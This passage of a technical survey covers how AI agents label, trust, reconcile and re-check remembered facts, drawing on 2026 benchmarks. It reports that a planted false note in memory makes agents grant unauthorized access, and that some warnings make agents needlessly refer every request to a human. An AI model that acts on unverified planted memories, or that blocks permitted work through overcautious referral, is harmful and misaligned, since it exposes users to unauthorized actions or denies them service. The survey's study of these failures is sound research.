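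|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones. Given one patch that worked and one that didn't, GPT-5.2-Codex would rate the working one higher about 58% of the time, Claude 55% and Gemini 51%, where guessing would give 50%. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, the instruction just lowered all the estimates by a similar amount. A statistical correction applied afterward reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01, but this kind of correction can't be used to identify the bad patches.

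*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, but concluded that the scores were still useful for ranking. An agent could therefore use them to choose which notes to check first, but not to decide that a note needs no check.

Newer models' stated confidence also fails to match their accuracy when a task has several steps. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested them as analysts searching a folder of invented financial documents. On a separate chart-reading quiz that took one or two steps, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 97.9% and it was right 97.1% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate but underconfident, with an average confidence of 89.3%. On the folder questions, which took two to five linked look-ups, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 82.9%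 of the time when the folder held only relevant documents and 78.9% when it also held irrelevant ones. According to Sánchez, the models state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong, though some of the paper's conclusions depend on how the automatic grader treats certain answers.

These studies measured confidence in answers and completed tasks, not in stored notes, and the difference affects what a harness should ask for. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines confidence at each step as the chance that the whole task will succeed, since several actions can be right at a given step. That number could help decide when to abandon a task. It is not useful as a label on a note such as "24 cans are in storage", because whether the note is true doesn't depend on whether the task succeeds.

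### How a guess becomes a fact

A plan that relies on several notes can be unreliable even if each note is well calibrated. Suppose a plan needs five independent inferences to be true, each with a probability of 0.9. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the model is overconfident and the real probability of each is 0.7, the chance is about 0.17. The inferences in an agent's memory are rarely independent, because several may rest on the same email. Without independence, the chance that five inferences with a probability of 0.9 each are all true can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, depending on how the errors overlap.

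Sánchez's results show a similar decline. When the folder held only relevant documents, all six models correctly answered every question that required two look-ups. With five look-ups, they were right 55% to 86% of the time, but only seven questions required that many, and each was asked three times.

Rewriting can also remove the doubt from a note. Suppose an agent writes on the morning of day 8:

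> The cola should have arrived by now.

That evening it condenses the day's notes:

> Cola delivery: day 8.

In the next session it updates its stock list:

> 60 cans of cola received on day 8.

Each version is a fair paraphrase of the one before, but the last reads like a delivery record, even though nothing new happened while the note was in storage. Zhan and colleagues tested only one rewriting, and even with their careful instructions, about one claim in eight lost its source status. If each rewriting carried that risk independently, a note would have about an even chance of losing its status after five.

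A harness can make this worse if it labels every tool result as observed. Agents often search their memory through a tool, so an agent's old guess would be labeled as observed when the agent reads it back. To prevent this, the harness needs to distinguish memory tools from tools that query the outside world, and keep the original label on any entry retrieved from memory.

Most of this is preventable if an entry derived from other entries never ranks above the weakest one it needs. A summary of a supplier's claim is still labeled a report, and a plan that depends on a guess is still labeled a guess. Confidence has the same limit, because the probability that several claims are all true can't exceed that of the least likely one. If two independent sets of entries each support an entry, the agent can rank it by the stronger set. A fresh check can also justify a higher rank, but the harness should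 record it as a new observation instead of promoting the old note.

The rule should cover only the entries that a note needs. Zhan and colleagues tried a cruder version that gave every note the most restrictive label of any source in the history the model used to write it. This cut unauthorized actions to 5.1%, but the agents completed only 5.1% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 53.9% when the labels were correct. The rule therefore works only if the dependency links are correct.

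### Storing more than one conclusion

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses an earlier point in this process, when the agent settles on one explanation. In the paper's example, an agent calls an online service several times and gets no reply. It writes "API X failed" and avoids the service from then on, so it never finds out that the service was only temporarily limiting traffic. The paper's system, BeliefMem, would store both explanations with a probability for each, and show both to the model when it later searches its memory.

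When new evidence supports a stored conclusion, the system uses the noisy-OR formula to raise the conclusion's probability from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), where Δ is the strength of the evidence. For example, evidence with a strength of 0.5 raises a probability of 0.7 to 1 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85. The system caps the probability at 0.99. When evidence supports a rival conclusion, the system lowers the first conclusion's probability to 0.25 and keeps the old value as history.

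Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. It completed 59.9% of them with half of the available memories and 58.7% with all of them. The best competing method, ReadAgent, completed 54.0%, and the same model with no memory completed 22.4%. On LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini, BeliefMem's average score for overlap with the correct answer was 42.4, while Mem0's published results average 41.0.

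The ablations suggest that BeliefMem benefited more from keeping alternative conclusions than from showing the model their probabilities. Success on ALFWorld fell to 28.7% when BeliefMem stored only the most likely conclusion, but only to 51.8% when it stored all the candidates and hid their probabilities from the model. The first drop probably exaggerates the benefit of keeping alternatives, because Mem0, which also stores single conclusions, reached 39.8%.

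In another test, Liao and colleagues started with 102 badly wrong conclusions in the memory and gave the system a mix of correct and misleading observations. BeliefMem ranked the correct conclusion above the wrong one nearly twice as often as a memory that stores single conclusions. It needed 4.75 updates on average to do so.

The probabilities deserve less trust. A model rates the strength of each piece of evidence, and Liao and colleagues state that the stored values are "not calibrated probabilities". The settings also force every new conclusion to start between 0.7 and 0.9, so a guess that the model rated at 0.3 would go into memory at 0.7. Like Hindsight's formula, noisy-OR doesn't discount repetition, so three readings of the same email, each counted as evidence of strength 0.7, would take the probability from 0.7 to 0.91 and then to 0.97. Because Liao and colleagues built the ALFWorld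 memory from expert demonstrations before the test began, the main results don't show how well the system works when an agent's own mistakes accumulate.

### Which fields to leave to the model

The harness should fill in any part of a label that it can copy or look up, and the model should supply only the parts that depend on meaning. The harness can limit the harm from the model's mistakes in those parts, for example by treating a note as inferred unless the model can point to a passage with the same meaning.

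| Field | What the model supplies | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | The passage that the note restates, if there is one | Sets observed or reported from the origin of that passage, and inferred otherwise |
| Raw log | Which message supports the note | Confirms that the message exists and was in the prompt |
| Time the fact held | The date, when it appears only in prose | Copies the tool's own timestamp when there is one |
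| Time recorded | Nothing | Sets it from the clock |
| Last checked | Nothing | Sets it after a fresh query to an authoritative source |
| Confidence | An estimate for one specific claim | Caps it at the weakest support, and corrects it using how often past notes with that score proved true |
| Rests on | The entries it says it used | Also stores the other entries in the prompt as possible support |
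| Replaces | A proposed replacement | Refuses it if the new entry has a weaker source than the old one |

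## Whether models heed the labels when they read

A correct label is useful only if it affects the decision of the model that reads it. Suppose an agent's prompt on day 9 contains two notes about cola: a count of zero from the storage system, and a supplier's later claim to have delivered 24 cans. Even if both notes are correctly labeled, the model may rely on the supplier's claim because it is newer, comes last, or sounds more definite.

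### The Memory Trust Gap

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested how well small models resist out-of-date notes. It used four sizes of the open model Qwen3, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In each of 300 scenarios, the model makes one small decision, such as which room to book, from three options, so a model that guesses is right a third of the time.

In half of the scenarios, the model needs a stored fact. For example, the user asks for their usual airline, and only a memory entry names it. When the entry was out of date, the models followed it in 92% to 100% of cases. Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust, but the prompt held no newer information, so it's hard to see what else the models could have done. The results are more informative when memory held both the old and the current value. The two smaller models then chose the old value half the time, and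 the two larger ones almost never did.

In the other half, the prompt also gives the current value from an authoritative source. For example, a calendar entry lists Room B while an old note lists Room A. Without a note, every model was right at least 98% of the time. An old note in plain form misled the smallest model in 19% of cases and the others almost never. Hu and Ramachandran then made the note look more credible in steps, partly by giving it a newer date. At the last step, the models followed it in 63%, 72%, 93% and 100% of cases, from smallest to largest. In one of these cases, the largest model answered gate A4, as in the old note, although the authoritative entry gave B12.

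To find out which features led the model to follow the old note, they varied four of them independently, which gave 16 versions of each scenario. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the share of cases in which the model followed the note, averaged over the settings of the other three features.

| Change to the old note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heading that marks it as notes | +23 points | +39 | +30 | +32 |
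| A date newer than the current record's | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| An official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| First in the prompt instead of last | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern as the larger Qwen models. The effect also occurs outside memory. The three smaller Qwen models followed the same wrong item more often when it appeared as a document than as a memory.

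Correct labels helped a good deal. Hu and Ramachandran compared prompts that held both items unlabeled, prompts that labeled each item with its source and time, and prompts without the old note.

| Prompt | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both items, unmarked | 49% right | 43% | 37% | 41% |
| Both items, with source and time | 79% | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| Current item only | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

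The last row is an upper limit, because Hu and Ramachandran already knew which note was out of date. The gains are also imprecise. For the largest model, the gain from source and time was 54 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 38 to 70.

All four models are very small by 2026 standards. The "authoritative tool" was a dated line of text in the prompt, so the models couldn't query anything. Each model made a single decision and didn't write notes that it would later read. Hu and Ramachandran also report that letting the models reason at length didn't help, but tested this only on the scenarios that needed the stored fact, which had no newer information to reason about.

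### What a date does when it is right and when it is wrong

Correct dates can work almost as well as removing the old notes. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) asked two models about 468 real facts that had changed over the years, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and gave them up to five retrieved statements with each question. When the statements included old and current values without dates, Qwen2.5 14B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly and GLM-4.6 answered 68.4%. Adding the year to each statement raised these scores to 98.3% and 95.7%. When software had kept only the latest value of each fact, the models scored 98.3% and 97.9% without dates.

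The undated scores are surprisingly low given that the current value nearly always came first in the list. For Qwen, a similar method that sorted the top results by date scored 22.9 points lower than leaving them unsorted. When Murshed reversed the order of the same statements, the score rose by 13.9 points. A harness that sorts results by date but hides the dates relies on the model to infer what the order means.

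False dates do the most harm to models that read dates well. Hu and Ramachandran checked separately whether their models could read the timestamps. The larger models could, and they were also the most affected when the old note carried a newer date. A difference of one day was enough to cause the effect, and larger differences increased it only slightly.

For the largest Qwen3 model, accuracy was 41% with no source or time, 95% with correct ones, and 0% at the last step of the credibility test. The last figure comes from a separate set of prompts, so the comparison is rough. But wrong metadata can plausibly be worse than none. A model with two undated notes has to guess and will sometimes guess right, whereas a false date gives it a good reason to choose the wrong note every time. Software that picks the newest entry will make the same mistake.

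A harness can misdate information by accident. For example, an agent might condense its notes on day 9 and copy "60 cans of cola in storage", a guess from the morning of day 8, into a new entry stamped day 9. The guess would then look newer than a stock count from the evening of day 8. If the harness shows the model only one date, it should show when the fact held or was last checked, rather than when the agent last rewrote the note, because rewriting a note doesn't verify what it says.

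### How larger models treat a source

Recent frontier models can nearly always identify the more reliable of two sources, but they differ greatly in whether they follow it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models short scenarios in which two sources disagree. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two track records and measured how much each model's choices changed. They did not score either answer as correct, but all else being equal, there is no good reason to side with the less reliable source.

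| Model | Named the more reliable source | Shift when the records swapped | Shift due to the time of the event | Right once a trusted record settled the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 99.8 points | 100% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 87.0 | 99.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 58.0 | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.2 | 100% |
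| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 | 100% |

Track records had little effect on GPT-5.4's choices, but whether two reports rested on separate evidence shifted them by 70.2 points in the main test. A harness developer therefore can't assume that a model uses a field just because it can answer questions about it. In the last column, the differences nearly vanish once the prompt contains a trusted record of the disputed fact, which is more reassuring. The scenarios are artificial and, like Hu and Ramachandran's, are static text.

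The bare name of a source seems to influence models even less than a track record does. In Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), an agent decides whether to grant requests for access, and its memory contains a false note that a user called Alice is an administrator. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted 81% of all requests. That figure depends on the mix of requests, because the agent granted everything that the false claim seemed to authorize. The share was the same whether the note attributed the claim to a user or falsely cited the "system of record". Three of the other four models did much the same, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 became noticeably more careful when the claim was attributed to a user.

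Expressing doubt in the sentence itself worked better. With "Alice is probably an admin", neither Claude model made any wrong grants, and the other three models made them on 24% to 40% of requests. But four of the five models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like the plain statement. Of the models that Kwon tried later, only GPT-5.4 rarely granted access wrongly with that wording, doing so on 5% of requests. When Sonnet explained its decisions, it usually noted that the claim was unverified but granted access anyway.

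This is awkward for a memory that marks entries as reported. Kwon tested the word inside a sentence, and a separate field might work better, but the results for a separate warning aren't encouraging. A warning that the clearance was never verified cut wrong grants from 77% to 18% with Sonnet, but had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen 2.5 72B. When the stored clearance was correct, the warning led Sonnet to needlessly refer 42% of requests to a human, and Haiku 74%.

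A harness could word the text and the label so that they agree, as in "The supplier says it delivered 24 cans; nobody has counted them." Kwon's scenarios are few and built by hand, so the exact percentages are not a good guide to other cases, but rewording a note takes very little effort.

### When the evidence is there and the model follows memory anyway

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow verified evidence when it conflicts with a remembered opinion or preference. In a typical case, a user has a favorite laptop, but the specifications show that another one is better for the purpose. The model should go by the specifications. With the full dialogue in the prompt, Qwen3-8B followed the evidence in 0.67% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 59.67%.

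Memory systems sometimes helped by giving the model less text. With DeepSeek, a simple search over the dialogue raised accuracy to 84.28% and a system called A-Mem reached 82.55%, but Supermemory lowered accuracy to 0.67%.

Better retrieval alone wouldn't fix this. With Qwen3-8B, A-Mem retrieved both the evidence and the conflicting preference in every case, but the model was right only 25.91% of the time. Across three of the memory systems, 61% to 62% of all errors came after the system had found the relevant memory. Qwen did no better at choosing between an old and an updated preference. A-Mem retrieved both in nearly every case, but Qwen picked the current one 24% of the time. DeepSeek picked it about 73% of the time with the same system.

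These failures look worse than those in the study by Zhang and colleagues, partly because the models are weaker and partly because the task is harder. The trusted record in that study states the disputed fact outright, whereas in MemSyco-Bench the model has to infer, with no hint in the question, that a preference isn't evidence about which laptop is better.

### Telling the model which note to prefer

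An obvious remedy is to put a rule in the prompt, such as "prefer the newest authoritative source". Some rule is needed because models have different defaults. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested conflicts between user memories and the written procedures that developers give agents. Models followed the procedure in 28% to 97% of the decided runs, depending on the model and the type of conflict.

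In Hu and Ramachandran's small models, the verbal rule had little effect and sometimes made things worse. Marking the right item "authoritative" did more, reducing reliance on the old note by 42 points in the 4B model and 33 points in the 8B model, but by 6 points or less in the two smaller models. Marking has the same weakness as removing the old note, since the harness must already be able to identify the right item.

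Larger models are better at following a rule for weighing evidence. Zhang and colleagues added material to the prompts of three Qwen models without adding new evidence. Restating the facts about each source in plain prose raised the effect of the track record from 1.0 to 25.6 points in one 27B model and from 4.6 to 13.6 in another. Arranging the same facts as a ledger made no clear difference. Adding a rule for how to weigh the evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both 27B models, though their response was still not dependable. The rule did not improve a 9B model's use of track records.

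Instructing a model to use the latest value has had similar results. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026), a model given this instruction and an ordinary text search answered correctly 65.4% of the time and gave an out-of-date answer 23.3% of the time.

General warnings can help on some questions and hurt on others. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek to use memory only where appropriate, and with the full dialogue this improved its results on conflicts with evidence by 31.6 points. But accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points on questions where the user's preferences should count. Asking "Are you sure?" after the answer was worse, lowering average accuracy by 9.9 to 27.7 points.

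Kwon's agents behaved even more crudely. When the prompt described the stored clearance as unreliable and told them to refer doubtful decisions to a human, they granted no unauthorized requests, but they also referred every request when the clearance was correct. Three models, including Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, decided every case correctly when they could compare the memory with a staff directory. The directory was always right in this test, but a real one may not be.

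### Settling the conflict before the model reads

The third option is for software to compare the entries and pass on only the result. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested a version of this on numbered facts, some of which contradict each other. The prompt includes the rule that a higher number means a newer fact. For each question, a text search returns ten facts. A model then lists those that answer the question, without choosing between them, and a line of code picks the one with the highest number.

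| Method, with GPT-4o mini | Average over four memory sizes | Largest memory (262,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly from the ten facts | 67.2% | 61% |
| The model lists the candidates, then a model picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| The model lists the candidates, then code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

The whole method gained 10.8 points, but only 2.0 of them came from replacing the model with code in the last step. Most of the gain came from making the model write out the candidates first, though the direct answers also used a setting that makes the output more random, which may explain part of the difference. Code is useful mainly because it always applies the rule in the same way and a developer can test it. It is also cheap, with the experiments' 4,400 evaluations costing about $3 in total.

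GPT-4o mini is an old model, but much newer ones also gain when they receive a settled answer. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested frontier models on logs of 1,024 lines, in which later operations depend on earlier ones, and asked what a given slot now holds. With the full log, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. With a snapshot of the settled state, both were right in all 40. In nine of its failures, Opus reached its output limit without answering, and in the other 13 it gave a previous value of the slot. Claude had no tools in this test. An agent that could run a script over the log might do far better, but software would again be settling the state.

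Filtering also protects the model from repeated bad notes. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes a small pilot in which a model that could see source labels answered 45 of 64 questions correctly. When five contradictory summaries were added, also with labels, it answered 32 correctly. When software kept the summaries out, the score necessarily stayed at 45 because the prompt hadn't changed. The pilot used one model, and many of its answers flipped when the options swapped places, so it shows only that labels can fail in this way.

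### What the software has to get right

Before software can choose between two entries, it has to recognize that they concern the same fact. In Murshed's tests, a method that matched full names put the current value first for 97.2% of questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", that share fell to 16.9%. Matching by similar spelling raised it to 71.4%, and applying the same matching to the question as well raised it to 83.1%. An agent that gives every product and supplier a fixed identifier would avoid many of these failures.

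The result of the software's check also has to reach the model. In Murshed's test, Graphiti, the engine behind Zep, correctly marked old facts as no longer valid in 157 of 179 cases, but its default search did not use those marks. The model that read the search results was right 59.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the search put valid facts first.

A rule that picks the newest entry lets a supplier's email displace a stock count, and it also fails on questions about the past. When Reddy and Challaram tried their method on 45 LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, it got 26 right, compared with 29 for direct answers. The difference could be due to chance, but one of the questions the method missed asked for the previous value, which its code was built to discard.

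Some conflicts have no single correct answer. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) collects 541 of them and compares fixed rules, such as newest entry, majority and preferred source, with responses that ask for more information or keep the alternatives open. Software therefore needs a way to leave a conflict undecided. The memory design in *STALE* (2026) classifies each assumption in a question as supported, outdated or unresolved. The two notes about cola would stay unresolved until the agent queries the storage system.

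## When to re-check a remembered fact

An agent with two conflicting notes, or one old note, can often get the correct information by querying the storage system or the bank. It can't check every note before every step, so the agent or its harness has to decide which notes to check and which to use unchecked.

### From the note to the log

An agent can look in up to three places. The note is the cheapest, since it is often already in the prompt. The raw log behind it takes longer to read, and a query to the live source usually costs the most, in fees, delay or a person's time. (There are exceptions. A stock query that returns one number can cost less than rereading a long email thread.)

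Checking a remembered fact against the log catches different mistakes than checking it against the live source. The log can show that the agent misread a price or never checked a claim, but it can't show that the price has since changed or that the supplier lied.

In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested going back from a summary to the full log. In their example, a model condenses "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences", and a later model call must determine whether a snack is safe. Their system, TierMem, keeps the full conversation in pages of about 1,000 tokens and links each summary to the pages behind it. For each question, the system retrieves summaries, and a small model called the router judges whether they are enough. If they aren't, the system reads the linked pages, then searches the rest of the log if necessary. The researchers trained the router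 to choose the log when the summaries lack an exact value, a negation or the source of a statement.

| Where the system looks | LoCoMo accuracy | Input tokens per question | Seconds per question | LongMemEval accuracy | Input tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 | 67.8% | 380 |
| Notes, then the log if needed | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 | 75.2% | 4,895 |
| Always the log | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 | 80.8% | 7,298 |

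Zhu and colleagues report that routing cuts input tokens on LoCoMo by 54.1%, but that figure excludes the router's own 584 input tokens per question. Including them, as the table does, lowers the saving to 46%. On LongMemEval the saving is 33%, and routing recovers a little over half of the accuracy lost by relying on notes, compared with about four-fifths on LoCoMo.

The router sent 39.0% of the LoCoMo questions to the log, including 71.7% of those that could be answered from the log but not from the notes. When it failed to send one of these, the notes often shared keywords with the question but lacked the detail needed to answer it.

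TierMem's links to the raw log also improved its accuracy. When it searched the whole log without using them, accuracy on the questions it sent to the log fell from 81.7% to 77.5%. The difference over all questions was only 1.5 points, but this is one of the few direct measurements of how much such links help.

After reading the log, TierMem can save the missing detail as a new note. In a test that ran the same questions three times, average token use fell from 3,958 to 2,419 per question, while accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.5%. Real users seldom repeat all their questions, so token use would usually fall less.

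None of this protects an agent from relying on facts that have changed since it stored them. The router checks whether a note is detailed enough, so it would accept a precise price from last month. To decide whether to query the live source, the agent needs an estimate of how likely the price is to have changed.

### A rule for querying the live source

Suppose a fact changes at random moments, λ times a day on average, and the agent last checked it t days ago. Divide those t days into n short slices. The chance that the fact stays the same during one slice is about 1 − λt/n, so the chance that it stays the same throughout is about (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt). The chance that the note is stale is therefore:

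1 − e^(−λt)

If acting on a stale note would lose L dollars, acting without a check loses L × (1 − e^(−λt)) on average. A check costs c dollars and prevents that loss. The agent should check when the expected loss is greater than the cost:

L × (1 − e^(−λt)) > c

Solved for time, this means checking once t exceeds −ln(1 − c/L)/λ.

Take a supplier's price that changes every 20 days on average, so λ = 0.05, and a check that costs $0.50.

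| Loss from acting on a stale price | Check if the last check was more than | Chance that the price is stale by then |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 or less | Never | – |
| $2 | 5.8 days ago | 25% |
| $10 | 1 day ago | 5% |
| $40 | 6 hours ago | 1.25% |
| $400 | 36 minutes ago | 0.125% |

When the loss L is much larger than the cost c of a check, the waiting time is close to c/(λL), so doubling the loss halves the wait.

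Whether an agent should re-check a remembered fact can depend on what it is about to do with it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address that an agent stored 60 days ago with a confidence of 0.72. The agent can reasonably use the address unchecked to send routine printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

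The agent should therefore apply the rule when it is about to use a note. A stale price does no harm if nobody acts on it, although a check made early in a job can also protect the notes written after it. Wang and colleagues add that a check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. If the agent will ship the parcel to the stored address whatever the customer answers, asking the customer is wasted effort.

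### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that the agent knows the rate of change, that the check is reliable, and that facts change independently of one another.

If the estimated rate of change is wrong, the waiting time will be wrong too. Suppose the price changes every two days instead of every 20. An agent that relies on a six-hour-old price for a $40 decision then faces a 12% chance that the price is stale and an expected loss of about $4.70, nine times the cost of the check it skipped.

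A harness can estimate the rate of change from its own records. If it compares prices every two days and 10 of 100 comparisons show a change, the estimate is −ln(0.9)/2, or about 0.053 a day. Estimates from small samples are imprecise. After 20 daily checks without a change, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15 a day, at 95% confidence.

Many facts change on a schedule or after a known event. If a supplier issues a new price list every Monday, a price from Monday afternoon is safe to use until the weekend, but one from Sunday night can hardly be relied on a day later. A stock count changes whenever the agent sells something, and the agent can detect that change from its own sales records without a separate check.

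The formula also treats the note as true at the start. That is fine for a count the agent has just made, but not for a supplier's claim the agent has never checked. If the note has probability q of being false at the start, and a false note doesn't later become true, the probability that it is false after t days is 1 − (1 − q)e^(−λt). With q = 0.2, the note needs a check after 1.3 days instead of 5.8 for the $2 decision, and immediately for the $40 decision.

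An unreliable check can wrongly confirm a note. Wang and colleagues prove that, with such a check, higher stakes can make checking worthwhile only up to a point, after which it is useless. Suppose a note has a 20% chance of being wrong, a $0.50 check gives the right answer 90% of the time, and declining to act costs $5. By their formulas, the agent should act without checking if a mistake would cost less than $10, check if it would cost between $10 and $160, and decline without checking above that. Above $160, the check isn't worth buying because even a confirmed note has a 2.7% chance of being wrong, which is too great a risk at those stakes. To act, the agent would need a better source or a person's approval.

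When one event changes several facts, applying the rule to each note separately wastes money. If a supplier goes bankrupt, its prices, delivery dates and contact details all become useless together. One query about the supplier would settle all of them, and dependency links can help the harness find the premise they share. An agent that finds one stale note should also trust other notes from the same source less.

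An agent that considers checks one at a time may check too little when an action depends on two doubtful facts. Before paying an invoice, for example, it may need to know that the goods arrived and that the account number is right. If either doubt is enough to stop the payment, settling only one changes nothing, so each check looks worthless on its own. Wang and colleagues saw this in their system AMV-Guard, which decides before each consequential action whether to proceed, check or decline. In one configuration, the system considered only one check at a time and carried out 17.0% of the safe actions. When it could also plan a second check, it carried out all of them and still let no harmful action through, but the average cost of its checks rose from 0.06 to 1.21 units.

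### What should trigger a check

A developer who can't estimate every rate and loss can tie checks to simpler conditions.

| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | Query any price more than seven days old | A price that changed yesterday |
| An event that bears on the fact | Query the stock after moving cans to the machine | Changes that nobody reported to the agent |
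| An irreversible action ahead | Confirm the account number before paying | Losses that build up through small, reversible steps |
| A surprising result | Query the stock when restocking fails | Errors that haven't yet caused any visible trouble |

Fixed expiry is the easiest to build, but it re-checks notes that don't matter. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, compared it with targeted checks in small simulated worlds where facts changed while an agent worked. The agent, running on GPT-4o mini, could use a step to learn the true value of one fact. In a world of interdependent tools, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were right at the end with targeted checks, compared with 31.3% with checks at fixed intervals. The gain was smaller in two worlds where objects and routes changed on their own (34.1% compared with 30.3%).

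The targeted method scored each fact on its importance to the task, its connection to the next action, the time since its last check, and the model's stated uncertainty. Song and Cai then removed these signals one at a time. Accuracy fell by 15.9 points without importance and by 12.1 without the connection to the next action, but by only 2.6 without the time since the last check. Removing stated uncertainty raised accuracy by 5.8 points, which fits the poor calibration of agents on long tasks, but lowered task success from 20.5% to 8.2%. Each check took a step that the agent could have used for the task, so an agent can have more accurate beliefs and still complete fewer tasks.

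Events work well when the harness receives the new value directly, because it can replace the old note without another query. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) tested this on four sets of questions about changing software, such as new configurations and library versions. When the model answered from an ordinary search, it gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time. Removing the old value from memory when the new one arrived reduced this to between 0% and 3%.

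For consequential actions, Wang and colleagues varied only the size of the possible loss, keeping the action and the evidence in memory the same. AMV-Guard checked in 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. In the high-loss cases, it never carried out a harmful action, while a version that ignored the size of the loss did so 64.2% of the time. Someone still has to specify the losses, and a wrong figure would affect all of these decisions.

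An agent should check the record after a surprising result before trying again, because a retry can make things worse. For example, an order may go through even though the tool returns a timeout, and an agent that repeats the order will get twice the goods. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a wrapper that checks whether the intended result already exists and retries only if it doesn't. The wrapper improved reliability with no change to the model.

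An agent can easily combine these triggers when deciding whether to re-check a note. The note's age and any relevant events affect the estimated chance that it is stale, and the next action determines the loss if it is. A surprise raises the estimated chance for every note that contributed to the failed expectation.

### Whether models know when to doubt a memory

An event is a useful trigger for a re-check only if the agent recognizes which notes it affects, and models often don't. *STALE* tests this with 400 invented scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it outright. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. Unrelated conversations surround the two remarks, bringing the total length to up to 150,000 tokens.

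Each scenario comes with three questions. The first is whether the old fact still holds. The second is worded as if it does, as in a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is an ordinary request, such as one for a commuting plan for the week, that the model can handle properly only if it applies the new information. The table shows averages across two kinds of scenario, those where the new remark is about the old fact itself and those where it affects that fact indirectly.

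| System | Asked directly | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| LightMem, with GPT-4o mini | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem, with GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

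Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the nine plain models. It usually recognized an outdated fact when asked about it, but usually accepted the same fact when the question assumed it was true. This matters for an agent that reads its own plans, because a step like "load the 60 cans that arrived this morning" also assumes a fact that may be outdated.

The 55.2% figure is rough. Sampling error alone is about three to five percentage points, depending on how closely the three answers in a scenario are related. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. Some scenarios also require a bold inference. In one, a user who had settled in Portland mentions a bark scorpion driven indoors by dry heat, and the model has to conclude that the user has moved. A careful assistant might ask instead. Newer models than those tested may do better.

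The memory product LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but still answered 56.1% of those questions incorrectly. The problem began when the new remark arrived. LightMem found the corresponding old note among its top three matches 60.5% of the time, but marked only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update.

As soon as a new remark arrives, CUPMem, a prototype by the benchmark's creators, looks for notes it affects, including notes on related topics. A model then decides whether to keep each note, replace it, or mark it as outdated or unresolved. This helped a lot when a question assumed the old fact but much less on ordinary requests, so even a correctly updated memory doesn't ensure that the model will use it.

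Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, measured how agents act on remembered facts. In their benchmark, MERIT, an agent learns a fact in one session, such as an agreed refund, and needs it for a tool call in a later one. In the hardest tasks, the fact changes between the sessions. The main study covered 23,440 sessions in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. An automatic test confirmed that the answer was available only in memory. Without memory, agents almost never completed these tasks.

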